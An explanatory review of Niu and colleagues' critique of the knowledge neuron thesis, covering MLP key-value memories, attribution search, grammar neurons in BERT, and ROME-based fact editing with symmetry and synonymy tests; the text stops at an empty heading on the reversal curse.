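# Niu et al.'s critique of the knowledge neuron thesis

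## The claim that facts are stored in neurons

According to the knowledge neuron thesis, large language models store each fact in a handful of neurons, which researchers can find and edit. On this view, when a model completes "The capital of Canada is" with "Ottawa", those neurons produce the answer. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, a spotlight paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked whether the evidence for the thesis is evidence of knowledge at all. They concluded that the thesis is "at best, an oversimplification" and that the neurons hold "token expression patterns", which are regularities in how tokens (words and pieces of words) appear together.

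### An MLP layer as a sum of neurons

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, carries one vector of numbers for each token and updates these vectors in a stack of blocks. Each block has two parts. Attention moves information from one token position to another, and the MLP layer, or feed-forward layer, processes each position separately. The MLP layers hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. Leaving out a constant term, the output of one such layer is a sum over its neurons:

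$$\mathbf{y} = \sum_i f(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i)\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the vector that arrives at a position. Its product with neuron $i$'s input weights $\mathbf{k}_i$ is large when the two match. The function $f$ turns this product into the neuron's activation, in the simplest case by replacing negative numbers with zero. The neuron then adds its output weights $\mathbf{v}_i$, scaled by its activation, to the output. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) called $\mathbf{k}_i$ a key and $\mathbf{v}_i$ a value, because the arithmetic is almost that of a key-value memory, a neural lookup table that compares a query with a list of keys and returns a blend of the matching values. (These are not the keys and values used in attention.) Newer models such as Llama 3 and Qwen3 compute the activation from two sets of input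 weights instead of one, but the output is still a sum of value vectors with one coefficient per neuron, as *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) explains.

To see what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues took a model trained on Wikipedia text, with 16 layers of 4,096 neurons each, and picked ten neurons at random from each layer. For each of the 160, they collected the 25 sentence beginnings in the training data that activated it most. Graduate students then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9, the patterns were mostly shallow. For example, one neuron in the first layer responded to text that ended in the word "substitutes". In layers 10 to 16, the patterns were mostly semantic, meaning that the texts shared a topic without any obvious similarity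 in wording. One neuron in layer 16 responded to passages about television shows.

The values were harder to interpret. Multiplying a value vector by the model's output matrix gives a ranking of possible next tokens. Geva and colleagues compared the top token in this ranking with the token that followed the text that activated the same neuron most. In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never matched. From layer 11 agreement rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. For one neuron in layer 15, the top token was "each", which was the next word in 68% of the 50 texts that activated the neuron most.

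A single neuron rarely determined a prediction. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every neuron in it. When the layer's top token did match a neuron's, it was a very common word such as "the" or "of" 60% of the time. So Geva and colleagues described a memory that stores a large number of text patterns, many of which combine to shift a prediction. They did not test whether any neuron held a fact about the world.

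### From patterns to facts

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) took that further step in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They wrote a fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, which in Niu and colleagues' example is (Canada, capital, Ottawa). Following earlier work, they counted a model as knowing a fact if it fills the blank in "The capital of Canada is ___" with the right word. They hypothesized that a few MLP neurons express each fact, and named these knowledge neurons. They studied BERT, an early transformer that predicts a missing word from the text on both sides of it. The version they used has 12 blocks with 3,072 MLP neurons each, about 37,000 in total.

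The search for the neurons behind "Ottawa" begins with an ordinary run of the prompt, which gives the activation $\bar{w}_i^{(l)}$ of every neuron $i$ in every layer $l$ at the position of the blank. Each neuron then gets a score. The search sets the neuron's activation to zero, raises it gradually to its original value, and measures along the way how steeply the probability of "Ottawa" responds:

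$$\mathrm{Attr}(w_i^{(l)}) = \bar{w}_i^{(l)} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P_x(\alpha\,\bar{w}_i^{(l)})}{\partial w_i^{(l)}}\, d\alpha$$

$P_x(\cdot)$ is the probability of the right answer to prompt $x$ when the neuron has the activation in brackets, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (neuron off) to 1 (neuron at its usual level). This technique is called integrated gradients, and Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps. Because only one neuron's activation changes in the formula as they wrote it, the integral equals $P_x(\bar{w}_i^{(l)}) - P_x(0)$, which is how much the neuron adds to the probability of "Ottawa". If the model gives "Ottawa" 60% with the neuron and 52% without it, the score is 0.08. The score measures the neuron's influence on this one answer and doesn't show what else the neuron does.

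Two thresholds then shorten the list. The first keeps the neurons that score at least 20% of the top score for a single prompt, so if the top score is 0.08, the cutoff is 0.016. Some of these neurons will relate only to the prompt's wording, not to Canada. The search therefore repeats the scoring with other wordings, such as "Canada's capital is ___", and keeps only the neurons that pass the first threshold in at least a set percentage of them. Dai and colleagues took the wordings from PARAREL, a collection of fill-in-the-blank prompts that gave them 27,738 facts in 34 relations, with an average of between eight and nine wordings per relation. They meant the second threshold to remove neurons that express "syntactic or lexical information", but Niu and colleagues later used the search to look for that kind of information.

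The required percentage starts at 70 and moves up or down in steps of five points until a relation's facts have between 2 and 5 neurons on average. Dai and colleagues ended up with 4.13 neurons per fact, most of them in the top layers. This figure cannot show that BERT concentrates a fact in four neurons, because a search with this stopping rule would tend to return only a few even if the fact were spread over thousands. Evidence for the thesis has to come from what happens when researchers interfere with the neurons.

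When Dai and colleagues set a fact's knowledge neurons to zero, the probability of the right answer fell by 29.03% on average, and when they doubled the activations, it rose by 31.17%. As a control, they picked about as many neurons based only on how active they were. Suppressing these lowered the probability by 1.47%, and doubling them also lowered it, by 1.27%. The effect of the knowledge neurons is striking for about four neurons out of 37,000. However, the percentages are relative, and much of whatever produces the answer still works after the neurons are suppressed. A 29% fall takes an answer's probability from 60% to about 43%, which may well leave it in first place.

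Other results tied the neurons to particular facts. Two facts shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average if they had the same relation and 0.09 if they had different relations. Dai and colleagues also collected sentences from the web and blanked out a word in each. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 when the sentence had named both subject and object and the object was blanked out, and 0.019 when the sentence came from a search for the subject alone. The neurons for Ireland's capital responded strongly to "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland" and weakly to a sentence that praised Dublin as a destination. However, the strongest examples for Ireland contain the word "capital" and the weakest do not, so neurons that only detect a familiar phrase would show the same difference.

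Dai and colleagues also tried to rewrite facts. They subtracted the vector for the old answer from the output weights of a fact's knowledge neurons, then added eight times the vector for a new one. BERT's answer changed in 48.5% of cases and became the intended one in 34.4%, while the same operation on random neurons never produced the intended answer. They presented this as a proof of concept and left open whether a transformer can use such knowledge generally, for instance in reasoning. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) uses their search to find neurons for knowledge about social bias.

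In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) proposed a second version of the thesis for models that write text from left to right. In this version, an MLP layer in the middle of the model retrieves the fact while processing the subject, and attention in later layers copies it to the position where the model produces the answer. The fact is stored in a whole weight matrix rather than in individual neurons, so their editing method, ROME, alters one such matrix. Niu and colleagues point out that this version places facts in the middle layers, while the first places them in the top layers. But the two groups studied different models and looked at different positions in the sentence, Dai and colleagues at the blank and Meng and colleagues mainly at the subject, so the findings may be compatible.

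### How to judge an edit

Much of the support for both versions comes from successful edits, so it depends heavily on what counts as success. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) formally defined the three usual measures of success in *Editing Large Language Models*. An edit might, for example, change a model's answer for the capital of Canada from Ottawa to Rome.

- **Reliability** is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer to the original prompt.
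- **Generality** is the share of equivalent prompts, such as "Canada's capital is ___", that get the new answer.
- **Locality** is the share of unrelated prompts, such as "The capital of France is ___", to which the model gives the same answer as before.

Yao and colleagues objected that rewording a prompt changes only its surface. Someone who learns a new fact can also draw consequences from it, so they added a fourth measure, portability, to test whether an edited model can do the same. In their example, an edit changes the university that Watts Humphrey attended from Trinity College to the University of Michigan. The edited model should then place him in Ann Arbor during his studies instead of Dublin. (Niu and colleagues retell the example with Harvard and Boston.) Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions that combine the edited fact with a second one, here the location of the new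 university. They dropped every case in which the model could not already supply the second fact, so that a wrong answer could not be explained by ignorance of it.

The table gives their percentages for GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on ZsRE, a set of factual questions. "KN edit" means editing through Dai and colleagues' knowledge neurons, and MEMIT is a successor to ROME that spreads its changes over several layers.

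| Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KN edit | 11.34 | 9.40 | 90.03 | 19.30 |
| Fine-tuning | 54.70 | 49.20 | 37.24 | 1.94 |
| ROME | 99.18 | 94.90 | 100.00 | 50.91 |
| MEMIT | 99.23 | 87.16 | 100.00 | 52.74 |

ROME and MEMIT scored close to perfect on the older measures, with generality around 90%, but only about 50% on portability. Niu and colleagues took this as a sign that the edits lacked robustness. That is still far better than fine-tuning, which continues training on the new fact. About half of the fine-tuning edits worked, but the model answered almost none of the follow-up questions correctly, so ROME must have changed something that the model uses beyond the edited sentence. KN edit's portability score is little evidence either way, because only about one in nine of its edits worked.

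Yao and colleagues also varied the name of the subject and asked for the relation in reverse. ROME and MEMIT mostly failed to carry an edit over to another name for the same subject, and most methods changed the relation in one direction only. These results are for single edits to early models such as GPT-J (2021). Later tests of many edits in a row gave worse results. *Knowledge Updating?* (2025) compares ten methods and reports that the reliability of ROME and MEMIT falls close to zero and that only WISE shows any portability, with a score of about 10.

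### Formal and functional competence

Niu and colleagues took another distinction from cognitive science. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) separates formal linguistic competence, the knowledge of a language's rules and statistical regularities, from functional linguistic competence, the ability to use language in the world. A speaker who says "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep" rather than "is asleep" shows formal competence, because the verb has to agree with "dogs", not the nearer singular noun "bedroom". Functional competence draws on reasoning, social understanding and knowledge of the world, and includes recalling facts.

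Evidence from the human brain motivated the distinction between formal and functional competence. Brain scans show a network of areas that responds when people listen to, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic or follow a computer program. People with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, can still play chess and reason about cause and effect. Mahowald and colleagues judged the language models of their time to be near human level in formal competence in English but uneven in functional competence. They suggested that models may need separate mechanisms for the two to use language as people do.

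The methods of the knowledge neuron thesis offered a way to investigate whether existing models have such separate mechanisms. A language model is choosing between tokens both when it picks "Ottawa" over "Rome", a matter of fact, and when it picks "are" over "is", a matter of grammar. Niu and colleagues reasoned that if the same methods can locate and edit both kinds of choice to the same degree, the same mechanism probably produces both.

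## Searching for grammar with the same method

To compare grammar with facts, Niu and colleagues needed grammatical questions with a definite wrong answer. They took them from BLiMP, a collection of English minimal pairs. A minimal pair is two sentences, one grammatical and one not, that differ in a single feature, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, and each set covers one construction. They used 16 sets, all testing agreement between determiner and noun ("those horses"), between subject and verb, or between a pronoun such as "herself" and the person it refers to.

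Minimal pairs let a test of an edit compare just two words. An edit to a model's answer for the capital of Canada could replace Ottawa with Rome, Vienna or any other city, and no test can cover all the replacements. In "Carl cures ___ horses", the rule of agreement determines both the right answer, "those", and the wrong one, "that", so an edit overturns the model's choice if "that" becomes more probable than "those". The comparison with facts is imperfect, though, because "those" is a common word that fits many sentences, while "Ottawa" answers few questions. The two kinds of prompt may therefore give different results for reasons unrelated to grammar or knowledge.

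### Two neurons for four words

Niu and colleagues ran their main experiment on BERT, the model in which Dai and colleagues had found knowledge neurons. They used a BLiMP set of 1,000 sentences, each with "this", "that", "these" or "those" before a noun. The set has 283 different combinations of determiner and noun. For each combination, they inserted it into all 1,000 sentences and blanked out the determiner, which gave 1,000 prompts with the same answer. They then applied Dai and colleagues' attribution search to each group of prompts, using the different contexts in place of different wordings of a fact.

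The method identified neuron 1094 in layer 9 for every combination with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". It identified neuron 2096 in layer 10 for 93% of the combinations with "this", 75% of those with "that" and none of the plural ones. Layer numbers start at 0, so these are the tenth and eleventh of BERT's 12 layers. The 93% and 75% are from the paper's main text, but its appendix lists 88% and 81%, with no explanation of the difference.

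In the appendix list, neuron 1835 in layer 11 came up more often than the singular neuron, for 92% of the combinations with "this" and 90% of those with "that". Niu and colleagues left it out because it also scored high in a few combinations with "these", and because suppressing it did not separate singular from plural well. So they chose the two "number neurons" partly by checking what the neurons do. Neuron 2339 in layer 9 came up for about a third of the combinations with "this" and a third of those with "these", but for none with "that" or "those". That pattern would fit nearness, which "this" and "these" both express.

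The same two number neurons appeared in three related BLiMP sets, which have irregular plurals, an adjective before the noun ("these gray books"), or both, so they respond to more than a regular plural ending. But they are not neurons for number in general, since neither is on BERT's lists for subject-verb agreement or for pronouns such as "themselves". When the blank was the noun instead of the determiner, as in "Craig explored that grocery ___", the lists had more than twenty neurons for singular and more than twenty for plural. Two of these, no. 1178 in layer 10 and no. 2995 in layer 11, are on every list for a plural noun in the blank, whether the noun has to agree with a determiner or with a verb. In BERT, then, the neurons seem to depend more on the kind of word the model has to produce than on the rule that governs it.

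### What happens when a number neuron is off

Niu and colleagues next set each number neuron to zero and measured the probability of 24 words that can stand before a noun. Suppressing the plural neuron made all the plural words less likely, including "several" and "both", and most singular words more likely. Words that go with either number, such as "the" and "my", changed little. The search had used only the four demonstratives, so the neuron also affects words that weren't used to find it. Suppressing the singular neuron had mostly opposite but weaker effects. They suspect that BERT detects plurals more easily because it often splits off the plural ending as a separate token.

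They measured each change relative to the smaller of the two probabilities, before and after:

$$\text{change} = \frac{p_{\text{post}} - p_{\text{pre}}}{\min(p_{\text{post}},\, p_{\text{pre}})}$$

This makes rises and falls symmetrical, so +100% means that the probability doubled and −100% that it halved. On their conference poster, Niu and colleagues report +316% for "this" and +208% for "that", making these words 4.16 and 3.08 times as likely. The changes for "these" and "those" were −124% and −158%, which means that their probabilities were divided by 2.24 and 2.58, or fell by 55% and 61% in ordinary percentages.

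Suppressing the plural neuron also made the word "scattered" significantly less likely, although grammar allows it before a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". English speakers use it mostly with plural nouns because of its meaning. Niu and colleagues found smaller shifts of this kind for "any", "all" and "unified", and concluded that the neurons reflect how often words occur together, not the rule of agreement. "Scattered" is weak evidence for that conclusion, because BERT's task is to estimate which word fills the blank, and "scattered" is more probable before a plural noun. Even if the neuron carried only the information that the noun is plural, suppressing it would make "scattered" less likely, as long as BERT used that information wherever it helps.

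Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, also object to setting activations to zero. Activations are seldom exactly zero, so this can put a model in a state that it never enters in normal use, which may itself harm performance. They prefer to replace an activation with its value on another ordinary prompt. The objection has less force against the number neurons, because general damage would be unlikely to make plural words less likely and singular words more likely while leaving the rest almost unchanged.

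Later work on BLiMP also suggests that such effects do not depend on setting units to zero. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) studied seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each BLiMP set, they picked the 1% of units whose activations differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. These units are entries in the vectors that pass between blocks, not MLP neurons. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on new pairs by 7.61% on average, against 1.68% for random units. The drop was also larger than for random units when they replaced activations with their averages instead of zeros. However, the drop varied from 0.76% in one model to 20.91% in another.

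### Large shifts, few changed answers

Editing the number neurons had large effects on probabilities but rarely changed which determiner BERT preferred. In the main set, BERT preferred the grammatical determiner in 100% of pairs before the edit and 94.8% after it. In the three related sets, the share fell by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points. The average changes for "those" and "that" together reduce the advantage of "those" about eightfold, so if BERT initially gives "those" 20 times the probability of "that", it still prefers "those" by 2.5 to 1 after the edit.

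Niu and colleagues argued that if the size of a probability shift measured how much knowledge a neuron stores, these neurons would not count as storing the knowledge, because the rest of the model still determines the choice. The result shows that BERT has other sources of information about grammatical number, but changing one choice in twenty is a considerable effect for one neuron out of about 37,000.

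For facts, Niu et al. cited the reliability scores that Yao and colleagues had measured for KN edit. On GPT-J, KN edit scored 1.66% on CounterFact, a set of false statements for models to adopt, and 11.34% on ZsRE. On T5-XL, a model with three billion parameters, it scored 47.86% on CounterFact and 22.51% on ZsRE. Even in the best case, it also changed the answers to about 43% of unrelated prompts.

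These percentages are not directly comparable with the 5.2% for grammar, because the models are different and a factual edit has to make one particular new answer the most probable, while the BLiMP test compares only two words. KN edit is also particularly unreliable. ROME, which changes a whole weight matrix, scored above 99% with GPT-J on both sets. KN edit's low scores are good evidence that a few neurons do not control a fact, but they do not show whether the MLP layers as a whole do.

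### Do facts and grammar localise alike?

Niu and colleagues used three measures to support the claim that facts and grammar localise to a similar degree. The first two are the average number of neurons that the search finds at its starting requirement of 70% of the prompts, and the percentage that it ends with. Both depend on arbitrary thresholds, so Niu and colleagues added a third, $R_1^2$, which compares the attribution scores of all the neurons.

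For each prompt, these scores form one long vector. The method scales every vector to length 1, places the $n$ vectors side by side in a matrix, and computes the matrix's largest singular value $\sigma_1$, which grows as the vectors come closer to pointing the same way:

$$R_1^2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2 - 1}{n - 1}$$

$R_1^2$ is 1 if all the vectors are parallel, since $\sigma_1^2 = n$, and 0 if they are at right angles to one another, since $\sigma_1^2 = 1$. For two vectors, $\sigma_1^2 = 1 + |c|$, where $c$ is the cosine of the angle between them, so $R_1^2 = |c|$. Suppose three neurons score 0.08, 0.06 and 0 on one prompt and 0.08, 0 and 0.06 on another. Scaled to length 1, the vectors are (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6). Their cosine is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so $R_1^2$ is also 0.64.

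A high value means that the same neurons matter across prompts, not that few neurons matter. Two prompts that depended equally on all of BERT's MLP neurons would get a 1, while two prompts that each depended on a different single neuron would get a 0. As with facts, the final number of neurons is not evidence of concentration either. In a master's thesis on how knowledge neurons form, Ariyama found neurons that met the criteria even in untrained models. The search can, however, show that the same neurons recur across prompts, as the plural neuron did.

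The table gives the lowest and highest values that Niu and colleagues found for determiner-noun agreement and for 34 factual relations from PARAREL. "Neurons" is the average number at the 70% threshold, and "threshold" is the percentage at the end of the search.

| Model | Neurons: grammar | Neurons: facts | Threshold: grammar | Threshold: facts | $R_1^2$: grammar | $R_1^2$: facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
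| BERT | 1.86–9.79 | 0.17–28.99 | 62–78 | 52–96 | 0.55–0.67 | 0.21–0.87 |
| GPT-2 | 0.06–1.32 | 1.54–42.13 | 45–62 | 65–95 | 0.15–0.24 | 0.27–0.76 |
| LLaMA-2 | 3.38–4.93 | 0.04–18.10 | 44–48 | 36–80 | 0.24–0.48 | 0.16–0.80 |

Only the ranges of the neuron counts for BERT and GPT-2 in the appendix are safe to use. The counts are sorted as text rather than by size (1.512, 10.462, 14.862, and later 2.008), and the relation names beside them are also sorted as text. This suggests that someone sorted the columns separately and that the counts no longer match their relations.

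For BERT, the grammar scores lie within the range for facts on all three measures, but that range is so wide that almost any result would fit. The same is true of LLaMA-2, though only three of the 34 relations ended with a threshold as low as those for grammar. In GPT-2, every grammar score is below every factual score on all three measures, so the claim that facts and grammar localise alike fails in one of the three models. Two of GPT-2's four grammar sets average about 0.1 neurons, so for most combinations no neuron recurred in 70% of the prompts.

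Niu and colleagues also compared layers and found that most of BERT's neurons for both grammar and facts were in the top ones, which contradicts earlier work that placed grammar in lower layers than meaning. But the search measures influence on the model's answer, and the top layers are closest to that answer, so the search may favour them whatever the task. The pattern does not hold in GPT-2, where 21 of the 30 neurons listed for the simplest determiner-noun set are in the first layer. In LLaMA-2, suppressing the neurons had less effect, which Niu and colleagues attribute to each neuron contributing a smaller share in a larger model.

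### One mechanism or several

Niu and colleagues inferred from these similarities that grammar and factual recall "may follow the same underlying mechanism". The word "mechanism" can mean a kind of process, such as MLP neurons making certain tokens more probable, or a particular set of components. Similar results from one search could at most support a shared kind of process. Determining whether models separate formal from functional competence requires comparing the components that each task uses.

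Hanna and colleagues made that comparison for ten tasks in five models with two to eight billion parameters. Five tasks were formal, such as subject-verb agreement and forming the plural of an invented word, and five were functional, such as naming a country's capital and tracking which object is in which box. For each task, they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between attention heads and MLP layers that is enough to do the task. To test a circuit for agreement, they ran the model on "The keys on the cabinet" but gave every connection outside the circuit the activation it has on "The key on the cabinet". They accepted the smallest circuit that kept at least 85% of the model's performance.

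They first measured overlap, the number of connections two circuits share as a fraction of all the connections in either circuit. The median was 0.15 between two formal tasks and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. Formal tasks share hardly more with one another than with functional tasks, so by this measure grammar has no distinct region. Because overlap is low in both cases, there is also little sign that a single mechanism handles all the tasks.

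The second measure, cross-task faithfulness, is how much of the model's performance on one task survives when only another task's circuit is intact. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 or 0.05 between formal and functional tasks, depending on the direction. When Hanna and colleagues grouped the tasks by these scores, all the formal tasks formed one cluster. The only factual task, naming capitals, was in a separate cluster with its reverse, naming the country. These results count against a single mechanism for formal and functional tasks, although even within each kind, one task's circuit usually preserved little of the performance on another.

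Every circuit included all of the model's MLP layers, which partly supports Niu and colleagues. Hanna and colleagues concluded that these shared layers are the main source of the overlap between circuits, though not the only one. Without them, the circuits shrank to half their size or less, but the median overlap over all pairs of tasks fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. Each MLP layer also contains thousands of neurons, and different tasks can use different ones.

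Newer evidence also points towards separate components. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, found similar circuits for sums in digits and sums in words, but largely different ones for arithmetic and grammar. The circuit for finding the first operation in "6 + 2 * 5" was of little use for analysing sentence structure, and vice versa. They caution that low overlap does not prove independence, because a few shared connections may account for much of the circuits' performance. Arithmetic is also a different ability from recalling facts.

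Models may not have a single mechanism for grammar. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that different kinds of agreement shared 15% to 23% of their units with each other on average, but only 6% to 8% with other constructions. No unit in any of the seven models was among the top 1% for all 67 BLiMP sets.

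## Editing facts with ROME and testing what follows

ROME edits succeed far more often than KN edits, so they more strongly support the claim that MLP layers store facts. Meng and colleagues first looked for where a model recalls a fact, then changed the weights there.

### Causal tracing

To find the place, they compared three runs of a model on one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right answer is "Seattle". In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally while the researchers record the vector at every token and layer. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so that the model usually gets the answer wrong. In the last run, they keep the noise but restore one vector to its clean value. The resulting gain in the probability of "Seattle" is that vector's indirect effect:

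$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

If the probability is 1% in the corrupted run and 10% after the restoration, the effect is 9 percentage points.

Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at the last token of the subject in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. At the end of the prompt, attention mattered more. When they froze the MLP layers at the subject in their corrupted state, restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, so the effect of those layers depended on the MLP layers above them.

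Niu and colleagues repeated the tracing on GPT-2 XL. For facts, MLP layers again had their main effect early and attention had its effect late, on average. But the MLP layers also had a weaker late effect, and for some individual facts they had effects both early and late. For determiner-noun agreement, this division between MLP and attention disappeared. For subject-verb agreement, MLP effects peaked around layers 30 to 35, above the attention peak around layer 25. Niu and colleagues concluded that the division is less stable than Meng and colleagues had proposed.

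The late MLP effect does complicate the proposal, but the agreement results are little evidence against it, because the proposal concerns only the recall of facts. They count more against Niu and colleagues' own suggestion that one mechanism handles both facts and grammar. If it did, the average traces for the two should look similar, but they differ.

### A rank-one edit

ROME changes the second matrix of an MLP layer, $W$, which turns the layer's activations into its output. It treats $W$ as a memory in which a "key" is the whole vector of activations at a position, not one neuron's input weights, and a "value" is the output that $W$ produces for that key.

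Suppose the edit is to make Rome the capital of Canada. ROME runs the model on "Canada" after 50 short random texts and averages the activations at the subject's last token, which gives the key $k_*$. It then searches for an output vector $v_*$ that leads the model to answer "Rome", with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Canada is a". Finally, it changes the matrix so that the key returns the new value:

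$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, records which activations tend to occur together, and helps to keep the edit from disturbing other memories. The change has rank one because it is a single column multiplied by a single row. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output moves by a fraction of the same change:

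$$\hat{W}k - Wk = \frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

If we leave out $C$ for simplicity and take $k_* = (1, 0)$ and $k = (0.1, 1)$, the fraction is 0.1. So the edit acts fully on the subject it was made for and weakly on subjects with different keys, which matters for nearly every test that follows.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues found that ROME worked best, on average, in the layers identified by tracing. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether this holds for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J answers correctly and edited each one at several layers. At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation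 in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer they tried except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. They also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The layer explained less of the variation in those cases, 58.5% on average across all the combinations, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

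These results weaken the argument that if editing a layer changes a fact, the fact was stored in that layer. An edit can succeed even in a layer where tracing finds little of the fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers contribute. They still credit tracing with showing that the subject's last token, where ROME makes its edits, is important.

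Hase and colleagues also drew a broader lesson, that a better understanding of how a model works may not always show how best to change it. Niu and colleagues accepted the tracing findings but rejected this lesson. In their view, editing falls short because it is confined to MLP layers, and a fuller account that includes attention would give better control. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Hase and colleagues wrote "may not always" and elsewhere called it unlikely that interpretability will never help with editing.

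### Symmetry and synonymy

Niu and colleagues added two requirements to the usual measures of an edit. Bijective symmetry applies to one-to-one relations, such as that between a country and its capital. If an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". Synonymous invariance requires an edit to hold when a term is replaced by an equivalent one. If an edit replaces "dentist" with "lawyer" as the person to see about a toothache, it should do the same for tooth pain.

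In Niu et al.'s examples, ROME's edits did not carry over to reversed statements or synonyms. The edited GPT-2 XL gave Rome as the capital of Canada but still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". It also recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain or "odontalgia".

Niu et al. ran a larger test of symmetry with two relations from PARAREL. For the 703 "capital" entries, they edited a country's capital and then asked which country the new capital belongs to. For the 234 "capital of" entries, they did the reverse, for instance making Ottawa the capital of Italy and then asking for Italy's capital. They tested synonymy with 568 entries about people's fields of work. For example, after changing "Anaxagoras works in the field of philosophy" to "linguistics", they had the model complete "Anaxagoras is a" with an occupation. In all three sets, an edit passed if the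 new answer became more probable than the old one. The table gives the percentages they report for ROME.

| Edited relation | Test | GPT-2 XL: reliability | GPT-2 XL: test | LLaMA-2 7B: reliability | LLaMA-2 7B: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of | Symmetry | 96.37 | 23.71 | 100 | 33.40 |
| Capital | Symmetry | 99.79 | 25.17 | 100 | 33.64 |
| Field of work | Synonymy | 99.82 | 52.35 | 100 | 58.36 |

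Niu and colleagues also edited a case of subject-verb agreement, changing "The authors near the taxi drivers are" to "is". The edited model then wrote "The authors near the dancers is" but still wrote "The pilots near the dancers are". They took this as a sign that ROME alters only an association between particular tokens. But the edit did carry over from taxi drivers to dancers, and a local edit should not affect sentences about pilots. ROME had built its key from "the authors", and the edit did not specify a new rule of English.

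### What the new criteria measure

The symmetry test has a similar problem. To pass it, the edited model has to rank Canada above Italy after "Rome is the capital of". But Rome is the capital of Italy, and a locality test could require the edit to preserve that fact about another country. An edit could hardly satisfy both tests, and keeping Rome as Italy's capital is arguably less damaging. An invented city would have made a cleaner test, because no earlier fact would conflict with the new one.

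ROME's design also makes failure on reversed prompts likely. The prompt "Rome is the capital of" doesn't contain "Canada", so the edited key is unlikely to come up. Meng and colleagues had already said that the two directions of a fact are stored separately and that changing both takes two edits, and the low scores confirm this limit quantitatively.

The synonymy data test a small inference from a field to an occupation, such as from "linguistics" to "linguist", which are not synonyms. The inference isn't certain, since a philosopher can work in linguistics. A score above 50% therefore suggests that the edit affected more than the sentence given to ROME. A shallower explanation is also possible. Many of the word pairs share a stem, so an edit that favours "linguistics" may also favour "linguist".

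Niu and colleagues don't report how often the unedited model already prefers the new answer, so we can't tell how much of each score comes from the edit. Meng and colleagues report this baseline for a different set of facts, scored by the same rule. Unedited GPT-2 XL preferred the false answer to the true one in 22.2% of cases, and in 24.7% when they reworded the prompt. If the baseline for capitals is similar, the symmetry scores of 24% and 25% on GPT-2 XL may reflect no carry-over from the edit, while 52% for occupations would be a substantial effect.

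*Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023), a later benchmark, includes the missing baseline. It keeps only cases in which the unedited model gives the original answer to the reverse question, so the unedited model's score for the new answer is zero. It also scores open questions more strictly, requiring the new answer to be the model's first choice. Another version uses yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of England is Paris. The table shows some of the paper's percentages for LLaMA-3 8B. AlphaEdit is a newer method related to ROME, while IKE changes no weights and puts the new fact and some examples into the prompt.

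| Method | Edited direction | Reverse, open question | Reverse, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.69 | 0.24 | 34.86 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.45 | 0.88 | 30.24 |
| IKE | 97.99 | 51.78 | 76.83 |

This benchmark also requires the model to overwrite a fact it knows, so the near-zero scores could hide a partial effect. Xu and colleagues checked for one by measuring the probability of the new answer. After most edits, it was no higher than before, so the strict rule doesn't explain why the weight edits fail. The yes-or-no scores are higher, perhaps because those questions name the edited subject and so activate its key. They would also rise if an edit just made the model more likely to answer yes.

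### The reversal curse

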